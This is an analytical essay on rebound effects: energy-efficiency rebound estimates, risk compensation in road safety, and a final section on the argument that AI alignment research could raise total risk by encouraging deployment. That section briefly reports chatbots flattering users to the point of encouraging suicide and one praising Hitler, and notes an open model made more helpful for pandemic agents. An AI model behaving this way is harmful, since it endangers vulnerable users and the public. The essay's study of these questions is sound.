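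The other 12 studies used a mix of methods, and their estimates averaged 71 percent. I would not rely much on that average, because it includes a study whose estimates for individual countries ranged from −2,716 percent for Brazil to 636 percent for Indonesia.

 

Brockway and colleagues also put 10 of the 12 at about 50 percent or more, although at least three of the main estimates in their table are 40 percent or lower. They give particular weight to a study by Barker and colleagues, who simulated the efficiency policies in the International Energy Agency's 2006 outlook and found a rebound of 52 percent by 2030.

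Bruns, Moneta and Stern (2019), in *Estimating the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect Using Empirically Identified Structural Vector Autoregressions*, tried to avoid most of these assumptions by working directly from American data on energy use, energy prices and GDP. They separated the unexpected movements in the three series into independent "shocks" and treated the shock with the largest immediate effect on energy use as a change in efficiency. They then followed energy use over the next few years. If energy use drops by 1 percent and later returns to its old path, the rebound is 100 percent.

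| Data | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, 1992–2016 | 78% | 94% | 101% | 101% |
| Quarterly, 1973–2016 | 61% | 90% | 116% | 123% |

The 90 percent confidence intervals after four years are 91 to 110 percent for the monthly data and 81 to 138 percent for the quarterly data. Both include 100 percent, so the results don't establish backfire, but they suggest that most of the saving disappears within two years.

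The method's main weakness is that it doesn't observe efficiency gains directly. An unusually mild winter would also cut energy use without much effect on GDP, and energy use would then return to normal. The method could misclassify this as an efficiency gain with full rebound. Seasonal adjustment removes the usual difference between winter and summer, but not the effect of an unusual winter.

Bruns and colleagues also discuss a problem with immediate rebound. Some of the rebound may happen at the same time as the efficiency improvement, and the method can't count that part. American carmakers, for example, used much of the improvement in engines to build heavier and more powerful cars, so fuel economy rose far less than engine efficiency. If some rebound is immediate and the true total is below 100 percent, the estimate will be too low.

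Bruns and colleagues reconcile a rebound near 100 percent with the long fall in the energy America uses per dollar of GDP by arguing that other sources of growth raised GDP much more than they raised energy use. Higher energy prices may also have contributed to the fall.

Berner, Bruns and colleagues (2022), in *Do energy efficiency improvements reduce energy use?*, extended the method to France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, and repeated it for the United States. They added 41 to 56 other economic series per country to reduce the chance that something else was driving the results. The estimated rebound after two years was 78 to 101 percent. This makes it less likely that the first result was peculiar to the United States. However, the two studies share three researchers and the same basic way of identifying efficiency gains, so if that approach is wrong, both results will be wrong.

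### Why the estimates disagree

*The rebound effect is overplayed* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2013) argues that the rebound is real but too small to undermine efficiency policy. It puts the behavioral response at 5 to 30 percent and the total rebound, including wider economic effects, at no more than 60 percent.

Their position is closer to the average of the general equilibrium models than it sounds. The ranges that Gillingham and colleagues consider plausible include a direct rebound of 15 percent, a respending rebound of 10 percent and a price rebound of 25 percent. At those rates, the household's own responses reduce 100 units of expected saving to 75, and the fall in energy prices then removes a quarter of the remainder, leaving about 56. The total rebound is therefore about 44 percent, before counting any effect on growth. The price figure is for oil, so the total may differ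 for electricity or gas.

Most of the remaining disagreement is about growth and innovation, where the evidence is weakest. Gillingham and colleagues doubt that anyone can say with confidence how American fuel-economy standards affect long-run energy use in the United States, let alone in China. They prefer estimates from experiments and household data, which identify cause and effect more reliably but leave out most of the economy. Bruns and colleagues' method can pick up responses anywhere in the economy, but the link between those responses and efficiency is much less certain.

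The studies also cover different kinds of improvement. Gillingham and colleagues distinguish a free technical breakthrough from a gain produced by policy, which may make the product more expensive or change it in other ways. In Mexico, a government programme helped households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners. Electricity use fell by only 7 percent after a household replaced its refrigerator, and rose after it replaced its air conditioner. The new appliances may have been larger or more pleasant to use, and households also received money from the programme. The results help evaluate that programme, but they don't isolate the response to efficiency.

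The type of technology probably matters as well. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos suggest that backfire is most likely with general-purpose technologies, such as steam engines and electric motors, which have many uses and make other inputs more productive. They expect it particularly when producers adopt these technologies early in their spread. Loft insulation has few other uses and does little for economic growth, so it should save energy. This would explain how Jevons could be right about steam engines but not about efficiency in general, though the line between the two kinds of technology is blurry.

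AI may be closer to the steam engine than to insulation, in that using less energy for each task could lead to much more use. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) argues that debate about AI and the climate has focused on direct effects, such as data centers' energy and water use, and neglected indirect ones. If a chip or a model needs less energy per answer, companies can offer more answers at the same cost and build AI into more products. The paper therefore rejects the assumption that technical efficiency alone will reduce environmental harm. Its argument doesn't establish that efficiency gains have already raised AI's total energy use, which would require an estimate of how much AI people would use if it had stayed less efficient.

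### The value of extra use, and how to limit the harm

An efficiency gain still has value when the rebound is large. Wagner, in *Nature comment*, describes the rebound as a good thing because it lets people afford more of what improves their lives. Even with a 100 percent rebound, people get more heat, travel or goods from the same amount of energy.

However, some of the harm from using energy falls on other people. Suppose an extra car trip is worth $3 to the driver and uses $2 of fuel. If its pollution does 50 cents of damage, the trip still leaves society better off. If the damage is $2, the trip does more harm than good, but the driver will take it anyway. Gillingham and colleagues make the general point that the rebound lowers welfare only if the harm to others exceeds the benefit to the people who use more energy.

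A tax can make drivers take that harm into account and cancel the incentive to drive more. A car that is 25 percent more efficient cuts the fuel cost of a mile by 20 percent, and a tax that raises the price of fuel by 25 percent brings the cost back to its old level. The household that used to burn 400 gallons a year now burns 320 for the same total cost, so it has no reason to drive further and no savings to spend elsewhere. Some of the rebound may return when the government spends the tax revenue.

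Brockway and Sorrell (2021) list carbon taxes and higher efficiency targets among the possible responses to rebound. The International Energy Agency included a similar correction in one of its 2019 scenarios. Lower demand would have made transport fuel cheaper, so the agency assumed that governments would raise fuel duty enough to keep the price to drivers unchanged. Brockway and colleagues found no mention of such an adjustment for other fuels.

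If a government caps carbon emissions by issuing permits for a fixed amount, and enforces the cap, greater use of efficient cars and factories cannot push emissions above it. Efficiency makes the permits cheaper, but it won't bring emissions below the cap unless the government tightens it, which should be easier once permits are cheap. Under a national cap, lower demand for oil at home can still reduce the world price and increase consumption abroad.

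It matters whether the limit applies to energy or to emissions. In one Scandinavian model, efficient homes had an energy rebound of about 40 percent but an emissions rebound of over 100 percent, because the households saved low-carbon electricity while the responses elsewhere in the economy involved dirtier energy. A cap on carbon, unlike a cap on energy, would have prevented the rise in emissions. Regulators can calculate those emissions fairly well from fuel sales, whereas a licensing system for AI would rely on much rougher estimates of risk.

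## How people respond to protection

The theory of risk compensation closely resembles the theory of the energy rebound, but the measurements are less certain. A gas meter shows how much gas a household burned after it insulated the loft, whereas researchers have to use speeds, following distances, crashes and deaths to infer how much danger a driver accepts.

### A lower price for risky driving

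In 1938, Gibson and Crooks wrote that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because drivers would learn how quickly they could stop and leave themselves less room. In *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, Keeler (1993) credits Lave and Weber with the first economic version of this idea, in 1970, and Peltzman with working it out more fully.

*Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) describes Peltzman's model, in which a driver wants to stay alive but also wants "driving intensity", which includes speed, thrills and recklessness. More intensity raises the chance of death, and a safeguard such as a seat belt makes that increase smaller. If the driver behaves as before, the chance of death falls by as much as engineers expect. But because extra intensity now adds less risk, a rational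 driver will usually choose more of it, and so lose part of the safety gain by driving faster or less carefully.

In the simplest version, the chance of death rises in proportion to intensity:

driver's chance of death = danger per unit of intensity × intensity

As with fuel, backfire requires an elasticity greater than 1, here the elasticity of intensity with respect to danger, again leaving out the minus sign. If that elasticity is 0.3 and a safeguard halves the danger per unit of intensity, the driver chooses 23 percent more intensity. The chance of death then falls by 38 percent instead of 50, so the compensation share is 23 percent.

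Peltzman's theory doesn't give a value for this elasticity. The economist David Henderson makes a similar point at Econlib by comparing the offset to the law of demand. When the price of something falls, people buy more of it, but not always so much more that their total spending on it rises.

The model also predicts that some of the danger will move to other people. A seat belt protects the driver in a crash but not a pedestrian, so if drivers who wear one become less careful, pedestrians face more crashes.

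In the 1980s and 1990s, roughly 35,000 vehicle occupants and 5,000 other people died on American roads each year. Suppose a safeguard halves an occupant's chance of dying in a crash, and drivers respond by having 23 percent more crashes. Occupant deaths fall to about 21,500, but other deaths rise to about 6,200. The extra crashes cancel about 30 percent of the expected reduction in total deaths, compared with 23 percent of the expected reduction in occupant deaths. A 78 percent rise in crashes would return total deaths to their old level, although fewer occupants would die than before the safeguard.

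### Peltzman's test of the 1960s rules

In the mid to late 1960s, the federal government required carmakers to fit seat belts, steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, stronger windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Peltzman tested the effect of these rules using American accident data from 1947 to 1972.

He first fitted an equation to death rates from before the rules, using alcohol consumption, young drivers, speed, the cost of accidents, income and a trend over time. He then used it to project what death rates would have been in later years without the rules, and compared these projections with the actual rates. He also compared accident data across places.

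The actual death rate was about as high as the projected one. The result Peltzman said he could state most confidently was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate", in a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). He also found that deaths had shifted from vehicle occupants towards pedestrians and that accidents causing property damage had increased. A flat death rate alone could mean that the devices didn't work, but these changes are what one would expect if the devices worked and drivers responded to them.

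Peltzman described the behavioral evidence more cautiously in his monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, also published in 1975, calling it broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

The result depends on the projection. If something missing from the equation pushed deaths up in the late 1960s, the rules would look useless even if they had saved thousands of lives. The *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, published with a reply, tried to reconstruct his equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction. It also objected that he had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones, and that his results across places conflicted with his results over time.

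Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman's death rates combined different kinds of vehicle, including motorcycles, whose riders the car rules did not protect. When Robertson revised the model to account for the vehicles involved and removed the measures he considered misleading, he found that regulation had reduced deaths.

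Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the series to 1981 and added variables such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some increase in pedestrian and cyclist deaths, but it was much too small to cancel the benefit to occupants. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset.

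Peltzman no longer defends the statistics. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still defends the theory, and says his critics dispute the size of the response rather than its existence. This describes Crandall and Graham fairly, but it describes Robertson less accurately, since he saw no evidence of riskier driving in the regulated cars.

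### Seat-belt laws

Seat-belt laws offer a better test than the rules of the 1960s because American states passed them at different times. Researchers can compare states with a law to states that didn't have one yet, instead of projecting a national trend. They can also look separately at pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who should die more often if belts make drivers careless.

Several early studies found that pedestrian and cyclist deaths were higher under seat belt laws. Vrolix describes work by Harvey and Durbin on Britain's 1983 belt law, after which casualties among car drivers fell by 23 percent, while deaths rose by about 8 percent among pedestrians and 13 percent among cyclists. Harvey and Durbin did not rule out other causes. One candidate is the breath testing for alcohol that Britain introduced around the same time, although it should have protected pedestrians as well.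 In the United States, Evans and Graham found 8.7 percent more pedestrian deaths and 14.3 percent more cyclist deaths in states where police could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else.

Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997. Their data included how many people actually wore belts, which most earlier studies lacked. People may be more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison could make belts look harmful. To avoid this, Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time, and then looked only at the changes in belt use that the laws had produced.

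The estimated effects changed a great deal. The figures below are elasticities of deaths per mile with respect to belt use:

| Method | Vehicle occupants | Other road users |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | +0.11 | +0.16 |
| Each state compared with itself | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| Only changes produced by the laws | −0.13 | −0.04 (not significant) |

Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence of compensation once they corrected for local danger. The uncorrected comparison seems to confirm Peltzman's theory, since other road users die more often where more people wear belts, but it also implies that belts increase deaths among the people wearing them. The correction reversed the effect on wearers and removed the apparent harm to others.

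Their estimate for other road users is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.28 to +0.20. A 10 percent rise in belt use would prevent about 460 occupant deaths a year. Even at the top of the interval, it would add only about 100 deaths among people outside cars, a modest offset of roughly a fifth of the lives saved. The figure of 460 already accounts for belted occupants killed in any extra crashes.

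A safeguard that saves fewer lives than expected isn't proof of risk compensation, because the forecast may have been too high. The government expected that raising seat belt use from 68 to 90 percent would prevent 5,536 deaths a year, but Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. If riskier driving explained the whole gap, it would have offset 46 to 73 percent of the expected benefit. Cohen and Einav instead attribute the gap to the government's method, which measured belt use among drivers in fatal crashes rather than among drivers in general.

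One of Cohen and Einav's results still fits Peltzman's theory. In one version of their analysis, deaths among people outside cars rose by nearly 9 percent in states that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a seat belt. The increase disappeared in another version, and Cohen and Einav suspected that it had some unknown cause.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia repeated the analysis with data through 2019 in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2022). They found that the stricter laws reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9 percent, and their main estimates again showed no effect on other road users. The 9 percent increase was no longer statistically significant with the longer data. But when they gave larger states more weight, deaths outside cars rose in three of four versions after states moved from weak to strict enforcement. There is therefore only weak evidence for compensation.

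Observations of drivers are mixed too. In an experiment by Streff and Geller, people who drove a go-kart first without a belt and then with one went faster once belted. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* describes a Dutch follow-up on real roads, in which people who never normally wore belts put them on at the researchers' request. They drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later. But when Newfoundland passed a belt law and use rose from 16 to 77 percent, drivers there changed their behavior much as drivers in Nova Scotia did without a law, except that Newfoundland's drivers slowed down on expressways.

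The Dutch drivers were probably unusual, since people who refuse to wear a belt tend to take more risks in other ways. They had also just put one on for an experiment, so they had good reason to notice it.

### Risk homeostasis

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim than Peltzman. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), he argued that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on its target level of risk, the amount of risk people are willing to accept. In his account, drivers constantly compare the risk they feel with this target. If they feel less risk than the target, they speed up or pay less attention until the two match, much as a thermostat turns the heating on in a cold room.

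Complete compensation is one possible result in Peltzman's model, but it is the normal long-run result in Wilde's theory. Under Wilde's theory, better brakes, roads and seat belts can reduce accidents only until drivers adjust. Wilde thought lasting improvements had to come from lowering drivers' target level of risk, for example by rewarding those who avoid crashes. A population with a fixed target would behave as if it followed a risk ceiling, a rule that allows an activity as long as its estimated risk stays under a set level.

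The long fall in road deaths is hard to reconcile with Wilde's theory. Evans points out that Americans were over ten times as likely to die per mile travelled in 1921 as in 1988. Wilde's followers can reply that the theory concerns risk per hour rather than per mile. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) states it in terms of accidents per hour, and allows that safety measures can reduce accidents per unit of output. If cars go faster, deaths per mile can fall while deaths per hour stay the same.

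That reply cannot explain a fall of this size. Average speeds would have had to rise more than tenfold to keep deaths per hour constant, for example from 20 miles per hour in 1921 to over 200 in 1988. Deaths per head of population also fell by more than half between the start of federal car regulation and 2012. Better medical care explains some of the decline, but Evans argues that no reasonable correction for crashes or injuries could remove the whole difference.

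Risk also varies too much from place to place for drivers to be keeping it constant. According to Evans, the death rate per mile on one class of rural road was more than nine times the rate on urban interstates. Drivers know that junctions are dangerous, but they don't drive through them carefully enough to remove the danger.

Wilde could answer that the target level of risk fell over the century. Masliah (2018), in *Risk Compensation*, summarises an objection to this by the road-safety researcher Rune Elvik. The theory can explain steady accident numbers by an unchanged target and falling numbers by a lower one, so accident figures can't contradict it unless someone can measure the target separately.

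Supporters of risk homeostasis often cite Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply, then returned to their earlier level within about a year. *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, a debate between Wilde, Robertson and Pless, includes the argument for the theory that drivers were extra careful until they discovered that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. The Swedish case is good evidence that people respond to danger they can feel. It doesn't show that they return to a fixed target level of risk after a safety improvement, because driving on the right is no safer than driving on the left. Almost any theory would predict that the accident rate would return to its old level once Swedes were used to the change.

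Hoyes and colleagues, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, reported support for Wilde from a driving simulator, where some of people's behavior more than offset a change in risk. But a simulated crash can't kill anyone, so a simulator is a poor test of how much danger people will accept.

In 1949, the statistician Reuben Smeed expected that drivers would nearly always use better roads to go faster, but he saw no reason why the number of accidents should stay exactly the same.

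### Taxis and racing cars

Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, which lets the driver keep steering and usually shortens the stopping distance on slippery roads. A German study predicted that the brakes could prevent 10 to 15 percent of severe crashes if every car had them. But German insurers found that cars with anti-lock brakes crashed more often than similar cars without them, perhaps because riskier drivers chose to buy cars with the brakes.

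A trial with Munich taxis, which Aschenbrenner and Biehl describe in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, avoided that problem. Researchers assigned drivers at random to taxis with or without anti-lock brakes, collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behavior in 1985 and 1986. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often forced other people to act suddenly to avoid a collision.

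The trial is some of the best evidence for large compensation because it combines random assignment with direct observation of driving. Measured by the number of crashes, the compensation share was around 100 percent. However, Evans reports that the additional crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, and concludes that the brakes reduced harm by less than expected. Vrolix describes a later year of data with no difference in the number or severity of accidents. Severe crashes are also so rare that a 10 to 15 percent reduction would be hard to detect in a single taxi company.

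Taxi drivers in Oslo with anti-lock brakes stayed an average of 2.2 seconds behind the car in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without.

Studies of ordinary cars are harder to interpret. Evans and Gerrish studied crashes in five American states and found that on wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32 percent less likely to run into the car ahead but 30 percent more likely to be hit from behind. The risk of being hit could have risen without any change in the driver's behavior, because a following driver with ordinary brakes has difficulty avoiding a car that stops quickly. On dry roads, however, cars with anti-lock brakes were 23 percent more likely to run into a moving car ahead, which the researchers thought suggested that their drivers were going faster or following more closely. Results for motorcycles are more favorable. In 2010 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety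 found that models with anti-lock brakes were 37 percent less likely to be in a fatal crash, although riders had not been assigned their brakes at random.

Racing drivers have a much stronger reason to respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk. In 2007, Sobel and Nesbit found that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. In 2010, Pope and Tollison studied a rule requiring drivers to wear a head and neck restraint. Henderson quotes their finding that the restraint "almost completely eliminated serious driver injury" while accidents per race increased.

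The size of the compensation in NASCAR therefore depends on which outcome is measured. The restraint led to more accidents, but it worked almost perfectly at preventing serious injuries to drivers because each crash became so much less harmful. The crashes still destroy cars and can endanger people who don't wear the restraint, such as track workers.

### Helmets and public health

The evidence that bicycle helmets lead to risk compensation is weak, although they are a common example of it. In one experiment, people who usually wore a helmet rode more slowly without one, while people who didn't usually wear one rode at the same speed either way. This suggests that regular wearers feel exposed without a helmet, but not that helmets make new wearers reckless.

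In 2019, Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of helmets and risky cycling. Eighteen did not support risk compensation, three were mixed and two supported it. Cautious people may be more likely to wear helmets, so the studies that only compared wearers with non-wearers could understate compensation.

Other people can also respond to a helmet. In England, Ian Walker measured how much room about 2,500 passing vehicles gave him on his bicycle, and found that drivers came 8.5 centimetres closer when he wore a helmet. The usual gap was more than a metre. Jake Olivier reanalysed the data and argued that the difference had no real effect on safety, but Walker disagreed.

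The repeal of motorcycle helmet laws in some American states tested whether people become more careful when they lose protection. Evans reports that deaths rose by about as much as one would expect if riders had not changed their behavior.

Health officials have often worried that protection against disease will encourage people to take more chances. Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau examined this fear in the *BMJ* in 2020, when some experts were warning that face masks would make people careless about other precautions against COVID-19. Six earlier mask trials, covering more than 2,000 households, had also recorded hand washing. Mask wearers did not appear to wash their hands less in any of the trials, and in two they reported washing more. The trials were not designed to test for risk compensation and did not settle whether mask wearers stood closer to others. Mantzari and colleagues concluded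 that the idea of risk compensation was a greater threat to public health than the behavior itself, because belief in it could delay useful measures.

Male circumcision reduces the risk of catching HIV, so it could encourage riskier sex. Across 15 studies of men who have sex with men, circumcised men were no more likely to skip condoms or have several partners. Much of this kind of evidence relies on self-reports, which are less reliable than direct measurements. Even so, if protection led people to take much more risk, studies should have found this more often than they have.

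### What predicts the size of the response

Some safeguards change behavior much more than others. James Hedlund, who reviewed the subject in a lecture in 2000, proposed that people are more likely to compensate when they notice the safeguard, it affects them physically or mentally, they have a reason to change their behavior, and they are free to do so.

These conditions fit most of the evidence from cars:

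| Safeguard | Do drivers notice it? | Does driving feel different? | Reason to take more risk | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beams inside car doors | Rarely | No | Ordinary | None measured |
| Seat belts | Yes | Slightly | Ordinary | Small or none |
| Anti-lock brakes in taxis | Yes | Yes, when braking | Quicker trips | Large |
| Head and neck restraints in racing | Yes | Crashes are less frightening | Winning | More crashes, far fewer serious injuries |

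The judgments in the middle columns are rough, and someone who already knows the results can easily adjust them to fit. Hedlund's conditions would be more convincing if researchers used them to predict people's response to a new safeguard before measuring that response.

The seat-belt results show that noticing a safeguard isn't enough to make people take more risks. Drivers notice a seat belt because they have to fasten it on every trip, but it doesn't change how the car handles. Better brakes and tires help the car stop and turn, and drivers can feel the difference immediately. Swedish drivers with studded tires took a bend faster than drivers without them, though they still kept a larger margin of safety. Partial automation changes the feel of driving even more, since it takes over some of the work.

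Many researchers therefore expect more compensation for safeguards that prevent crashes than for those that only make crashes less harmful. The racing restraint is an exception, because drivers responded to it even though it doesn't prevent crashes. Evans offers a possible explanation. An ordinary driver's chance of dying on any one trip is so small that halving it hardly affects how he drives. In the Indianapolis 500, the death rate per mile was about 1,400 times higher than on ordinary roads. Death and injury are real possibilities for a racing driver, so protection against them affects his driving much more.

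The reward for taking risks also varies between activities. Trammell points out that an airline pilot who flew as recklessly as possible would save passengers only a few minutes and a little money, so safer planes give airlines little reason to fly more dangerously. A racing driver, by contrast, may win by going slightly faster. Compensation should be largest where danger is the main thing keeping people from a large gain, and smallest where extra risk would gain them little more.

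This also explains how a safeguard can increase the number of accidents at first and reduce it later. Hardly anyone would fly if planes crashed as often as the first prototypes did, so early safety improvements led to more crashes by making air travel possible. Once flying was common, further improvements made each flight safer, and the extra flights offset much less of that gain.

Rules can limit how people respond to protection. Traffic laws do this only weakly, because police enforce most of them loosely. According to Evans, a small fine can still affect speed more than the risk of death does, because drivers think the fine is much more likely. If a city improves its road surfaces but enforces the old speed limit, drivers cannot use the extra grip to go faster, though they can still pay less attention.

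### Why delays make compensation hard to measure

People need time to learn what a safeguard does. A driver with new brakes may discover how well they work only after several emergency stops. In Janssen's Dutch study, drivers who had just started wearing seat belts kept changing their behavior after the first tests. A study that lasts a few weeks could miss most of the response.

Some responses take longer to appear because they involve more than how people drive. Parents may let teenagers drive sooner, or people may travel in bad weather that would once have kept them at home. Vrolix cites both as possible forms of compensation, and neither would appear in a study of speeds on a particular road.

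A safeguard can also take years to spread. The American safety rules of the 1960s applied to new cars, and many older cars without the required equipment were still on the road when Peltzman's data ended in 1972. The expected benefit was smaller than it would be once those cars were gone, so a modest improvement was easier to mistake for none.

Waiting longer creates a different problem, because roads, medical care, drinking habits and fuel prices all change over ten years and affect the number of deaths. Comparing states that passed a law at different times solves some of this problem. Anderson and colleagues followed the results of strict seat-belt laws for several years and found that occupant deaths were about 4 percent lower in the year a law took effect and 8 percent lower after four years or more. The benefit should have shrunk if drivers had gradually become more reckless. Deaths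 among other road users showed no clear change.

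## The argument that alignment research could raise total risk

The claim that safety research could raise total risk rests mainly on reasoning. Road-safety researchers can compare deaths before and after a seat-belt law, but nobody can do that for AI systems that don't exist yet. Casper argues that safety research lowers the cost of building very powerful systems, so companies build more of them. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that a safeguard can postpone a failure until the system is powerful enough to do much more damage.

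### Casper's argument

In his interview with Shapira, Casper used "Jevons paradox" broadly, for anything that makes an activity cheaper or reduces its downside and so encourages enough extra use to raise the total risk. He thinks a company becomes more willing to build a very powerful system whether the danger has fallen or the company only believes it has. He struggles to see how AI deployment could be an exception, but gave no estimate of how strongly companies respond.

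He is fairly sure that he would halt three research programmes if he could: automated alignment research, which uses AI systems to do the work of alignment researchers; scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors; and superalignment, which tries to align systems smarter than humans. He would exempt research that only removes capabilities. His own work includes making models ignorant in certain dangerous areas.

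The exemption fits Casper's argument, because a less capable model is usually less tempting to deploy. But a company that can remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model may feel free to publish that model for anyone to download, which is the kind of response he fears alignment could cause.

Casper also supports a pause in AI development, and said he would happily slow it down tenfold. In practice he favors taxes on AI companies, stricter requirements and more legal liability. Shapira, who also wants a pause, complained that attacking alignment research makes the case for a pause harder to explain. Supporting a pause is consistent with objecting to alignment research, though. A strictly enforced pause would work like a cap on carbon emissions, because companies could not respond to a safety gain by building more. Casper's objection to alignment research would then be much weaker, at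 least until the pause ended.

Casper's earlier position was milder. His 2025 essay *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge* argued that AI companies and their allies put too much emphasis on alignment. He drew a comparison with nuclear technology, which reliably produces electricity or destroys cities, depending on what its users want, so the remaining danger comes from people and institutions. In the discussion below the essay, he wrote that he was not saying alignment solutions shouldn't exist.

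### Risk in the place of coal

In Casper's analogy, risk takes the place of coal. A company accepts some risk to get useful work out of an AI system, much as a mine owner burns coal to pump water. Better alignment means less risk for the same work.

| | Steam engines | Cars | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | More work per ton of coal | Less danger at a given speed | Less risk from a given system |
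| What becomes cheaper | Pumping water, making iron | Driving fast | Building and releasing powerful systems |
| Total that may rise | Coal burned | Deaths and injuries | Expected harm |
| Who bears the cost | The engine's owner | Mostly the driver | Mostly the public |
| Who decides | Many businesses | Millions of drivers | A few companies, at first |

The condition for backfire is also the same: when risk per use halves, deployment has to more than double.

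How likely that is depends on how much of a company's cost comes from risk. Suppose that expected losses from lawsuits, lost customers and disasters make up a fifth of the cost of deploying a system, and computing and staff make up the rest. Halving the risk cuts the full cost by only 10 percent. Deployment would more than double only if its elasticity with respect to cost were above about 6.6, which is extremely high. If risk makes up 90 percent of the cost, halving it cuts the full cost by 45 percent, and an elasticity of about 1.2 is enough. Casper's argument is therefore much more plausible for a system that a company is holding back because it is dangerous than for an ordinary chatbot.

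The response also has an upper limit, because reducing a developer's fear of an accident can't make it deploy more than it would if safety were no concern. Suppose a company already deploys 80 percent of that amount, counting more dangerous systems as additional deployment. It can expand by at most 25 percent, so halving the risk per use would still cut total risk by at least 37.5 percent.

### Risks that alignment leaves in place

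These calculations assume that alignment reduces every kind of risk, but Casper thinks it reduces only a small part of the total. For every catastrophe that happens despite a responsible developer's best efforts, he expects 10 or 100 caused by people who neglect good practice or want to do harm.

This greatly reduces the growth in use needed for backfire. If the ratio is 10 to 1 and the catastrophes are equally severe, completely preventing the unavoidable accidents removes only one-eleventh of the risk, so total risk rises if use grows by more than 10 percent. At 100 to 1, growth of just over 1 percent is enough.

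Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, makes a related argument about artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform humans at almost any mental task. He thinks the main danger is the power such systems would give people, whether or not the systems go out of control. In his view, much alignment work brings that power closer without making the world less vulnerable to it. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

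But Casper's ratio is a guess, and some of his examples suggest alignment research could reduce the larger category too. In 2025, a version of ChatGPT flattered users excessively, sometimes to the point of encouraging suicide, and xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler. Casper says researchers understood the causes well enough by the end of 2023 to prevent both. If he is right, cheaper and simpler methods might have helped, since companies would have had less reason to neglect them.

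An alignment researcher made a similar point in reply to Casper's essay. Some scientists study potential pandemic viruses at biosafety level 2, although much stricter level 4 laboratories exist. The researcher argued that this is a reason to make level 4 technology cheaper and get people to use it, and doesn't mean that inventing it was a waste of time. Casper agreed that it was good to have level 4 laboratories. They also show how his mechanism could work, because strict containment lets scientists study viruses that would otherwise be too dangerous.

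### Where the comparison with coal and cars breaks down

Unlike an ironmaster, who pays for all the coal he burns, an AI company would not pay for most of the harm from a global catastrophe, so it has too little reason to be careful. A safety gain also changes its behavior less, because a company that ignores harm to the public isn't limiting its risks to prevent that harm. Regulators and customers may limit those risks instead, and a safety gain could reassure them.

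Alignment can also increase use without changing how anyone feels about danger. When Casper explained his argument, Shapira replied that it might not depend on the Jevons paradox, since an AI that understands what people want and does it is a better product. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and Its Discontents*, note that training models on human feedback has arguably been crucial to their commercial success. The limit set by restraint doesn't apply to this growth, because customers want more than they did before. But growth from cheaper or more capable models doesn't count against safety research.

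Coal users and drivers can learn from experience. A mine owner sees the fuel bill, and a driver who follows too closely may have several near misses before a serious crash. A company deciding whether to release a system that could cause human extinction has only its own and others' estimates of the risk. If it relies too much on a new safeguard, it may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

Shapira and Casper disagree about how often people will be able to recover from AI failures. Casper expects most failures to leave time for repairs, so adding up harms over many uses fits his view fairly well. Shapira thinks a superintelligent system's first failure could be impossible to recover from. In that case, alignment research may be worth doing even if it leads to much more deployment, because without it the first serious attempt to build such a system could end in that failure.

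The response is also hard to predict because there are so few companies. When thousands of ironmasters face lower costs, their decisions add up to a fairly smooth increase in output. A company with one frontier model either releases it or doesn't, so a safety improvement might have no effect for years and then lead the company to release it.

Even a careful company may control a technology only briefly. In April 2022, OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 with strong safeguards, and Casper has never found evidence that any online community regularly used it to make sexual deepfakes. Stable Diffusion, a similar system that anyone could download, followed in August. Its training data included a lot of pornography. Non-consensual deepfakes have since become easy to make. Casper concludes that making one system safe does not make the wider technology safe. That is a good reason to expect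 less from safeguards on a single product, but it isn't an example of safeguards backfiring, because nothing suggests that OpenAI's safeguards led to Stable Diffusion's release.

### Solving the problems that leaders can see

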